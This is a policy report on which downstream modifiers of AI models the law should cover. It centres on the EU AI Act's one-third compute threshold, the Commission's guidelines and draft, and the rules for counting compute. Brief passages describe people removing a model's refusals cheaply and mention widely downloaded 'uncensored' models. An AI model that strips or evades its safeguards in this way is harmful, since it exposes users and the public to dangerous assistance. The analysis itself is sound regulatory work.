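# Which downstream AI modifiers to regulate: compute thresholds and risk-based criteria

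## Modified AI models and the question of who is regulated

A downstream modifier is a person or organisation that changes an AI model developed by someone else, known as the upstream developer. Hospitals, banks, software firms, university labs and hobbyists all modify models, because they cannot afford to train a large one from scratch and adapting an existing one can cost very little. Most of these changes are harmless and many are useful, but a few make a model more dangerous, either by giving it new abilities or by weakening the protections that the upstream developer built in.

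Lawmakers have so far written their rules for AI models mainly with upstream developers in mind. A law that also covers modifiers has to specify which ones. It can use a measurable criterion, such as the computing power used for the change, and the European Union already has a numerical test of this kind. Or it can rely on a judgement, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe that the change raises risk. The choice depends largely on whether computing power is a good guide to added risk, and on how serious a problem it is for people not to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

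### Upstream and downstream

The models at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, uses this term, while much of the research literature calls them foundation models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe the chain of businesses around such a model in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Chip makers and cloud companies such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services supply computing power, and firms such as Scale AI supply data. An upstream developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, uses both to train the model. Modifiers then obtain the model, directly or through a hosting site, and change it. App stores and similar platforms distribute the results to users. One company can have several roles in the chain. OpenAI, for example, trains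 models and also runs a store for products that other people build on them.

Williams and colleagues call modifiers "downstream developers" and define them as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise alters another actor's model. The definition excludes people who use a model without changing it.

How much a modifier can do depends on its access to the model. Some upstream developers publish a model's weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can change them in private, and the upstream developer has little chance of noticing. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers train the model further through an API, a software interface that takes requests and returns results. These developers can inspect the training data and cut a customer off, but the customer never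 sees the weights and may not know enough about the original model to tell what a change has done to it. Williams and colleagues list this split in knowledge between upstream developers and modifiers among the difficulties of regulating modifiers.

Modifiers vary widely in size and skill. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Many other modifiers are individuals working alone.

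### How many modifiers there are

Nobody has a full count of modified AI models. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, where uploaders can record which model they started from. The site's *Models* page listed 3.19 million public models in late 2026, including originals.

The firmest counts of derivatives (models made by changing another model) cover single model families. A Hugging Face report of August 2026 counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, which covered the report, also cites Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000. Constellation Research, quoting the same report, gives 82,506 derivatives for Google's models and 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of the year.

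*hf derivatives monthly*, a table on Hugging Face, gives a wider count. It lists the 20 organisations whose models have the most derivatives, and their totals add up to about 424,000. The table is undated, but its Qwen figure of 134,553 lies between the 113,000 that Hugging Face (2026) reported in March and the August number, so it probably dates from the spring or early summer. The sum may count some models twice, since a model can descend from two organisations' work, and it omits organisations below the top 20. Half a million derivatives on this site by the end of 2026 is a reasonable guess.

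The number of derivatives can overstate the number of modifiers, because one person can upload hundreds. About half of all models on the site also have fewer than 200 downloads. But the site has no record of models that companies modify and keep private, or of those that customers fine-tune through an API. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Williams and colleagues, though many of those clients may never have modified a model.

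Small modifiers also reach more users than they used to. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced the download history of 851,000 models. According to Hugging Face's summary of the study, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and much of their work consists of adapting and repackaging other people's models.

There are so many derivatives that even a legal test with a low error rate would misclassify many of them. A rule that wrongly covered 1% of the derivatives in the table would impose duties on the makers of about 4,200 models.

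### What modifiers do to a model

An upstream developer starts with pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Most modifications start from the upstream developer's final weights.

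Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data, such as a few thousand legal questions with good answers. It can change all the model's weights. To save compute, developers can instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. The derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly* include about 226,000 adapters and 167,000 ordinary fine-tunes. Most of the rest are quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines.

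Continued pre-training trains a model further on a large new body of text, using the same method as the original training, typically to teach it a language or field that the original data covered thinly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, people or an automatic check score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This method needs no correct answers to copy and suits tasks with a checkable outcome, such as writing code that has to pass a test.

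In distillation, a new and usually smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture, for instance by averaging them, and needs almost no training. Merges are also hard to count, and the Hugging Face table lists zero merges in every row, which can't be right.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank techniques by how far they customise a model. Rewording the prompt ranks lowest, followed by changing settings and then by systems that retrieve a company's documents for the model to use in its answer. Fine-tuning, which they take to include reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, ranks near the top, and distillation ranks highest. The ranking measures depth of change rather than danger, and even on that measure distillation's place is debatable. A distilled model may share no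 weights with the model it imitates, so it could as easily be called a new model as a modified one.

Changes that leave a model's weights alone are the most awkward for lawmakers. A modifier can give the model a tool such as a web browser, or write a program, known as scaffolding, that splits a job into steps, calls the model on each step and feeds the results back in. Scaffolding turns a chatbot into an agent that works unattended for long stretches. Williams and colleagues count tools, scaffolding and prompting as modifications. Including prompting is hard to reconcile with their exclusion of people who use a model as it comes.

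*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything around the model belongs to the system. On that definition, someone who adds tools to an unmodified model has built a new system, and a law about modified models would not apply to them. The distinction has already mattered in court in China's AlienChat case, which the paper describes. The court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

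### How a change can raise risk

A modification can add capabilities that could be misused, even if nobody intends harm. For example, a company that trains a model to find software flaws in order to fix them ends up with a model that would also find flaws for an attacker.

A modification can also weaken safeguards, the measures an upstream developer builds in to prevent harmful use. A typical safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. Some modifiers remove refusals on purpose. In late 2026, the trending models on Hugging Face included two with "uncensored" in their names, each with more than 1.7 million downloads. Other modifiers weaken refusals by accident, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often. There is evidence that both kinds of change can be cheap.

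Added capability usually shows up in test scores, but lost safeguards may not, because a model can do as well as before on every ordinary benchmark while answering questions it used to refuse. In both cases, the risk also depends on the original model. Removing refusals from a weak model exposes little because the model has little dangerous knowledge. Williams and colleagues therefore expect modifications of highly capable models to be the more likely source of unacceptable risk, though they add that a large enough improvement to a less capable model could also create such risk.

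There are few proven cases of harm from modified models. Williams and colleagues say this is partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular change, and partly because journalists rarely look at whether anyone had modified the model. To help with tracing, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on both versions. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, the fault probably lies in the modification or in the setting where the modified model was used.

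### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more operations. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2×10^11) × (2.5×10^13) = 3×10^25 FLOP.

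The same formula gives the compute used for a modification when the modifier's own tokens replace the original ones. Training an adapter takes up to about a third less compute than the formula gives, because the program can skip computing updates for the weights that stay fixed. Reinforcement learning takes more, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used on each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. For merging and scaffolding, the formula gives a result close to zero, however much they change what the model can do.

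### Specific and general criteria

Williams and colleagues divide the criteria for deciding which modifiers to regulate into specific and general ones. A specific criterion is measurable, such as whether the modifier used more than a set amount of compute. A general criterion requires judgement. Their example is whether the modifier has "reason to believe" its changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

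Compute is only one of the facts that a specific criterion could use. The paper also lists the number of people the modifier employs, the compute that went into the original model, whether the upstream developer permits "significant" modifications, and whether the conditions behind the original model's safety case still hold after the change. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.) The paper classes this last item as a specific criterion, but deciding whether a safety case still holds requires judgement and is often hard, so the two kinds of criteria are less distinct than their names suggest.

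In their view, an ideal test would identify modifiers whose changes have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or are sufficiently likely to have done so. It would cover them only if duties on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what the upstream developer is already required to do. Regulators can't measure added risk directly, so any specific criterion is an easily measured proxy for it.

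Williams and colleagues say that any criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game, and not overly inclusive. These requirements conflict with each other. A threshold based on staff numbers is easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for risk because one person working alone can remove a model's safeguards. It is also easy to game because a large company can do the work through a small subsidiary. Lowering a threshold until it covers every risky change will usually cover many harmless ones too.

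A general criterion matches risk well because it is defined in terms of risk, and Williams and colleagues expect it to need fewer updates as techniques change. However, it is hard to measure whether a modification meets the criterion. Two honest modifiers who make the same change to the same model can disagree about what they had reason to believe, and neither can be sure that a regulator will agree with them.

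### Four example modifiers

Four hypothetical modifiers let us compare tests on the same facts. All four start from the model in the calculation above, which has 200 billion parameters and took 3×10^25 FLOP to train. That is three times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

| Modifier | Change | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of the original's compute |
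|---|---|---|---|
| A: a hospital | Fine-tunes on 100 million tokens of clinical notes | 1.2×10^20 | 0.0004% |
| B: a language firm | Trains on 10 trillion tokens to add a language | 1.2×10^25 | 40% |
| C: an individual | Removes the model's refusals with 1 million tokens | 1.2×10^18 | 0.000004% |
| D: a security firm | Trains the model to find software flaws | 1.5×10^24 | 5% |

The language firm uses ten million times as much compute as the individual, but its model has roughly the same knowledge as the original, with one more language. The individual adds no knowledge, but the model now answers requests it used to refuse. The security firm adds a capability that is valuable to both defenders and attackers. Its 1.5×10^24 FLOP is enough for ordinary training on 1.25 trillion tokens, or fewer if much of the work is reinforcement learning. The hospital probably adds the least risk of the four.

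Most people would probably rank the individual and the security firm as the riskiest, but that ranking is debatable. For example, refusals that work in English may fail in the new language, which would make the language firm's model riskier than it looks. The four also differ in what they can be expected to know. The individual knows what the change was for, while the hospital may have weakened its model's refusals without knowing it and would find out only if someone tested for it.

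## The European Union's one-third compute threshold

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on "providers". A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. This clearly covers a company that trains a model from scratch. But when someone changes another company's model and publishes the result, it is unclear whether they have developed a new model or only altered an old one.

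Two of the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its binding articles, mention modification. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 states that the duties that follow from a modification should cover only that modification. Neither these recitals nor the articles specify how large a change must be before the modifier becomes a provider. Read literally, recital 97 could make anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model a provider, and Hugging Face alone hosts hundreds of thousands of derivatives.

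The main attempt to fill this gap is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission published the text in July 2025 and formally adopted it on 19 November 2025 as document C(2025) 7719, with different paragraph numbers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so modifiers have good reason to follow them.

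### The test and its number

The Commission starts from the Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law. Under the guide, a product may count as new if it has undergone "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission concludes that someone who modifies an AI model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. This test is separate from the Act's rules on "substantial modification", which concern high-risk AI systems.

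The Commission does not define "significant". It offers an indicative criterion instead, meaning a sign that points to a legal conclusion without settling it:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The compute used in ordinary training is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, and most modifications leave the number of parameters unchanged. A modifier therefore usually crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the upstream developer did. The four example modifiers all start from a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, so their threshold is about 8.3 trillion tokens, or 10^25 FLOP.

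In a worked example, the Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 2,000 chips. The individual who removes the same model's refusals needs the equivalent of 40 minutes on one chip.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, for example because the developer has not disclosed it, and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP because it normally treats a model above that level as general-purpose if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video.

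The threshold is "indicative", and how much flexibility that allows is debatable. The legal test is whether there has been a significant change, so a modifier who stays below one third could still be a provider in principle. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, likewise says that compute is not the only thing that could show a significant change. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a narrower account that treats the threshold as the whole test: modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

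The guidelines give some support to the narrower account. The European Commission lists exceptions to the 10^23 criterion in both directions, since a model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose and a model below it may be general enough. It lists no such exceptions to the one-third threshold for modifiers. A modifier below that threshold is probably safe from enforcement for now, but a court could read the Act differently.

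### Why a third, and why a relative threshold

The European Commission made the threshold relative because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the number of parameters. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on a set of documents takes a hundred times as much compute as training a 2-billion-parameter one on the same documents. A fixed threshold would cover light changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. The Commission wants to treat models equally whatever their size, and it doesn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones.

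This argument supports a threshold that rises with the number of parameters. But a third of the original compute also rises with the amount of original training data, and the Commission gives no reason for that. The guidelines' annex includes two small language models, one with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. If someone trained each on 5 trillion new tokens, this would take 42% as much compute as the original training for the first model and 14% for the second, so only the change to the first would pass the threshold. One possible defense is that new data makes less difference to a model already trained on a lot of text, which may be true. But tying the threshold to the original data also means that it rises automatically whenever upstream developers train on more data.

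The Commission set the threshold at one third because it expects a model modified with that much compute to change significantly, but it cites no experiment. The expectation is plausible, since few people would use 2,000 chips for four months to leave a model much as it was. However, it doesn't cover modifications below the threshold, and a proxy for risk has to work for those too.

The Commission derives a reason for each duty from the expected change. Technical documentation is justified because authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how its properties have changed. A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content are justified because a change of this size uses a lot of data. When the original model has systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will alter that risk. The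 original provider's risk assessment therefore won't cover the change, and someone else has to assess it.

By this last argument, the original provider should foresee smaller changes. An upstream developer that publishes its weights can easily predict that someone will remove the refusals, and the Commission could reasonably expect the developer to account for this before release. Leaving the individual out of scope would then be a deliberate decision to hold the upstream developer responsible. The weakness of this argument is that the developer cannot stop a modification once the weights are public, even one it predicted.

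The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". It accepts that few modifications may meet it now, but expects more to as modifiers use more compute. It also says its approach may change as technology and the market evolve.

### The April 2025 draft

Three months before it published the guidelines, the Commission had proposed a very different rule. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, set a fixed threshold of about 3×10^21 FLOP for the basic duties, a third of the 10^22 FLOP then proposed as the dividing line for general-purpose models. Anyone who exceeded the lower threshold and placed the modified model on the market would have been presumed to be a provider.

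The draft had two tests for the additional duties that come with systemic risk. If the original model already had systemic risk, the modifier took on those duties by using more than about 3×10^24 FLOP. If it did not, the modifier took them on when the original compute and the modifier's compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided that the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure.

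For the model in our examples, the final guidelines raised the threshold for the basic duties about 3,000-fold, from roughly 3×10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A modifier would have crossed the draft threshold by training on under 3 billion tokens, which many companies could do. The relative rule raised the threshold less for smaller models, by about tenfold for an original model that took 10^23 FLOP to train.

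The final text dropped the addition test from the section on modifiers, which left a gap. Suppose an upstream developer spends 9×10^24 FLOP on a model, just under the systemic-risk line, and a modifier adds 2×10^24, bringing the total to 1.1×10^25, which is over the line. Under the draft, the modifier would have had to assess the model for systemic risk. Under the final text, the modifier has used only 22% of the original compute and is presumably not a provider. The Commission had explained in April that this case matters because nobody has assessed the original model for systemic risk, since no assessment was required. The Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would first have to learn of the model and then decide who its provider is.

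If the modifier passes one third, the model's total compute may still matter. Under the European Commission's annex on counting compute, that total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights the model starts from. A modifier who adds 3×10^24 FLOP to a model that took 8×10^24 would therefore become a provider, and the model's total of 1.1×10^25 would apparently trigger the presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines discuss modifiers of models that already have systemic risk, but not this case.

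The draft also applied similar thresholds to upstream developers that changed their own models. The final text drops this and treats everything the original provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An outsider can therefore become a new provider by training the model further, while the upstream developer may only have to update its existing paperwork if it does the same additional training.

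In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, assumed that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk. This helps explain why the Commission was willing to set such high thresholds, though the final text does not repeat the assumption. It is a strong assumption for modifications that use little compute to remove a model's refusals, and a rule that depends on it would need supporting evidence.

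### Counting the compute

A threshold measured in FLOP needs rules about which operations to count. The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it counts the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has it, the Commission uses a broader cumulative figure that generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

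The broader figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10. Synthetic data that anyone can download does not count, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

The count also excludes compute used for testing a finished model, for exploratory experiments that only inform the researchers, and for training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission does not say how to count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. These attempts resemble synthetic data, so this compute probably belongs in the broader figure, but it is less clear that it contributes "directly" to parameter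 updates under the narrower one. The security firm's total could depend heavily on whether this compute is included.

In distillation, the compute used to train the larger "parent" model does not count. A developer could train a small model on the outputs of one that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and count only the compute used to train the small model and perhaps to generate the outputs. The small model might gain far more ability than its compute figure suggests. The exclusion is understandable, since a distiller often doesn't know how much compute the parent took, but it makes compute a weaker measure of capability for distilled models, and distillation is one of the most effective ways to transfer capability.

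When someone merges several models by combining their weights, the Commission counts the compute used for all of them toward the merged model's total. It does not say whether the same rule applies to a modifier's share, the "compute used for the modification". If it does, a hobbyist who averages two equally large models on a laptop is treated as having used 100% of the original model's compute and is a provider. Otherwise, the hobbyist has used almost no compute.

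Developers can calculate the total from the model's design, with the usual formula, or from their hardware:

compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × average utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Either way, the provider must document its assumptions, and the estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. In the April draft, the Commission presumed approximations valid if they changed the result by less than 5%.

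A 30% margin of error can determine whether a firm is in scope. The language firm actually uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^25, but an honest estimate of 9.3×10^24 would be within the margin and put it out of scope. If the estimates for the modification and the original model are each off by up to 30%, in opposite directions, a modifier whose true share is anywhere between about 18% and 62% could fall above or below the threshold. The margin applies only to genuine error, not deliberate underestimates, but it makes the threshold much less precise than "one third" suggests.

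### Changes made through an API

The compute threshold applies only to downstream modifiers, which the European Commission defines as actors distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A contractor that fine-tunes a model for its developer is therefore not a downstream modifier.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it is less clear who has modified it, because the customer chooses the data while the upstream developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that it will decide case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the upstream developer would count as the modifier in most cases. The customer may then never become a provider, however much compute the fine-tuning uses.

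This makes some sense, because a developer that runs the training can also supervise it. But the developer, unlike the customer, may not know what the change is for.

### What a modifier has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider of a model without systemic risk has four main duties under Article 53 of the Act. It must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission, following recital 109, limits all four duties to the modification. The hospital, if the rule covered it, would have to describe its own training and its clinical notes, but not how someone else trained the original model. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

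Modifiers who release their work under a free and open-source licence, publish the weights and earn no money from the model do not have to prepare the technical documentation, give information to other companies or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier becomes a provider, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they will often have to do this before training starts. In the notice, the modifier has to state the compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated the figure. Under the heavier duties of Article 55, it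 must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

It is unclear whether recital 109 also limits these heavier duties. In the April draft, the European Commission said that it did not, and that the modifier had to do a new risk assessment for the whole modified model. The final text omits that statement without replacing it. The Commission's earlier reading makes more sense for safety, because the danger of a modified model depends on what the original could already do. It is also far more burdensome for the modifier, particularly if the upstream developer shares little about its own tests.

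The modifier can contest the classification by arguing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Which models count as most advanced changes as the field progresses, so the language firm could point out that newer models have overtaken a base model that took 3×10^25 FLOP. It could not argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the European Commission accepts safeguards only as a way to fulfil the duties.

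### The four modifiers under the rule

The table applies the final rule and the April draft to the four example modifiers, assuming all four place their models on the EU market. Using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others, so the hospital could meet this condition without publishing its model.

| Modifier | Compute used (FLOP) | Final rule, original compute known (threshold 10^25) | Final rule, original compute unknown (threshold 3.3×10^24) | April 2025 draft |
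|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hospital | 1.2×10^20 | Out | Out | Out |
| B: language firm | 1.2×10^25 | In | In | In, with systemic-risk duties |
| C: individual | 1.2×10^18 | Out | Out | Out |
| D: security firm | 1.5×10^24 | Out | Out | In, basic duties only |

Only the language firm exceeds the one-third threshold. Its duties are easy to defend, because it has trained on 10 trillion tokens that the upstream developer never saw, and people who build on the model would want to know what was in them. The threshold is therefore a sensible basis for requiring documentation in this case, but it is a poor test of risk because it misses the individual and the security firm, the two modifiers most people would worry about.

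The wording of the legal test might still cover the security firm, because training a model to find software flaws could well be a significant change in its capabilities, even at 5% of the original compute. If the Commission treated the one-third threshold as only "indicative", it could classify the firm as a provider, which the firm would have no reason to expect from reading the FAQ.

The individual's case is harder. Removing refusals adds no capability, so the Commission would have to find that it significantly changes systemic risk. Common sense suggests that it does, but the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, and the Commission does not count safeguards when it classifies a model, which implies that the risk already existed. Both readings are tenable, and a court would have to choose between them. The individual's compute would have fallen below even the much stricter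 threshold in the April draft by a factor of more than 2,000.

### When the original compute is secret

Under the fallback thresholds, a modifier's obligations can, oddly, depend on whether the upstream developer has disclosed its training compute, even if the modified model would be identical either way. Suppose a fifth modifier uses 5×10^24 FLOP on the same base model. If the upstream developer has disclosed that training the original took 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 and the modifier is out of scope. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3×10^24 and the modifier is in scope, with all the systemic-risk duties.

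The discrepancy depends on how much compute was used to train the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the ratio of the true threshold to the fallback equals the original compute divided by 10^25 FLOP. That ratio is 3 in our example and would be 100 for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the divisor is 10^23 FLOP, so the true threshold for a model just below the systemic-risk line is also nearly 100 times the fallback.

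One argument for the fallback is that modifiers need some number to work with, and a low one is cautious because it errs towards regulating more of them. It also gives modifiers a reason to ask upstream developers for the original model's training compute, or to prefer models whose developers publish it. The fallback should not apply very often, because anyone who has the weights can count the parameters. The only missing figure is the number of training tokens, which developers often publish or leave enough clues to estimate.

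The modifier bears the consequences when a developer keeps its training compute secret. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the technical documentation that providers keep for the AI Office covers computational resources, while the documentation for companies that build on a model covers such things as its intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. The AI Office may therefore be able to find out the figure that the modifier lacks. It could remove much of the anomaly by requiring developers of systemic-risk models to publish their training compute, or by telling modifiers which threshold applies.

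### Several changes in a row

Many modifiers update their models repeatedly. The Orrick analysis notes that the guidelines leave unclear whether a modifier must add up the compute from successive changes. Suppose the security firm trains its model in three rounds of 4×10^24 FLOP each. No single round reaches 10^25, but the total is 1.2×10^25, the same amount the language firm used all at once.

Adding the rounds together seems the better reading. The Act defines the systemic-risk threshold by the "cumulative" amount of computation, and the Commission treats a model's whole life as continuous. Orrick relies on both points when it advises modifiers to keep a running count. A rule that ignored earlier rounds would also treat identical models differently because of how their makers scheduled the work.

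Chains of different modifiers are harder to handle, because a derivative of one model often becomes the starting point for another. If four modifiers in turn each spend 30% of the first model's compute, the total compute behind the last model is 2.2 times the original, and modifiers have supplied more than half of it, yet none of the four has passed one third. Making the last modifier responsible for everyone's changes would be unfair if the others kept no records, but if it isn't responsible, nobody has to document how the final model was made. The guidelines do not specify which model counts as the "original model" in such a chain.

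### Changes below the threshold

The Act and the guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier is not a provider. The law firm Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed, so Orrick recommends that providers include reporting duties, audit rights and limits on modification in their contracts.

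That advice suits a commercial API better than a model that anyone can download. A developer that restricts modification may lose the Act's open-source exemptions, which require a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that threaten public security, but does not specify which terms qualify. The developer would also struggle to enforce a licence term against someone it can't identify.

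Orrick also describes an exception, based on the Blue Guide, under which a company that markets a modified model under its own name becomes responsible for it. If this were applied strictly, the threshold would rarely matter, because nearly everyone who uploads a derivative does so under their own name. A strict reading is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers "only if" the change is significant, and the Commission is unlikely to enforce it.

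### Developments in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but there is no sign that the amendments altered the one-third rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Most notably, it delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists 11 changes and reports that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force.

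The regulation changes supervision by giving the AI Office exclusive oversight of many AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also provides the underlying model. A modifier that passes the threshold and builds a product on its own model would probably answer to the AI Office for both the model and the product, unless a sector-specific exception applied.

The larger change is that the rules now have penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so even a modifier with almost no revenue could in theory be fined millions of euros.

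Modifiers may also have to comply with the Act up to two years before the developers whose models they use. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 compliant. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that someone who significantly changes one of these older models after that date seems to have no such grace period for the modification.

It is not publicly clear whether any modifier has notified the Commission. Article 52 of the Act (reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The list could eventually show whether modifiers are notifying the Commission, but it would include only those who change a model with systemic risk or whose changes take a model past the systemic-risk threshold. Other modifiers who pass the one-third threshold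 do not have to notify anyone.

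## Other numerical tests: total compute, cost, data and company size

The EU's one-third threshold compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. Lawmakers and researchers in the United States have mostly considered other measures, such as the total compute behind the finished model, the cost of the modification or the revenue of the company making it. The same modifier can be regulated under one of these tests and exempt under another.

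If a base model took 9×10^25 FLOP to train and a modifier trains it with another 1.5×10^25, the modification adds 16.7% to the original compute and brings the total to 1.05×10^26. The EU threshold for modifying this model is 3×10^25 FLOP, so the modifier is out of scope in Europe, provided the figure for the original compute is available.

### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a rule that would cover this modifier. They wanted to close a gap in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards that figure. Counting all fine-tuning would be the simplest fix, but regulators would then have to track a huge number of trivial changes, because fine-tuning is very common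 and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or several added together:

counted compute = original + fine-tuning, if fine-tuning > 0.15 × original
counted compute = original alone, otherwise

The model is covered if its counted compute exceeds 10^26. Our modifier passes both steps, with a share of 16.7% and a total of 1.05×10^26. A modifier who used 1.3×10^25 on the same base would not pass, because a 14.4% share is too small to count, even though the true total is 1.03×10^26.

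The 15% is meant to be the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model's general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The law relates training compute to test loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. In the simplified form they use, loss is proportional to compute^(−0.15). They estimate the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, so they require a fall of about 2% to be 95% sure that an improvement is real. The compute needed for that is

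0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

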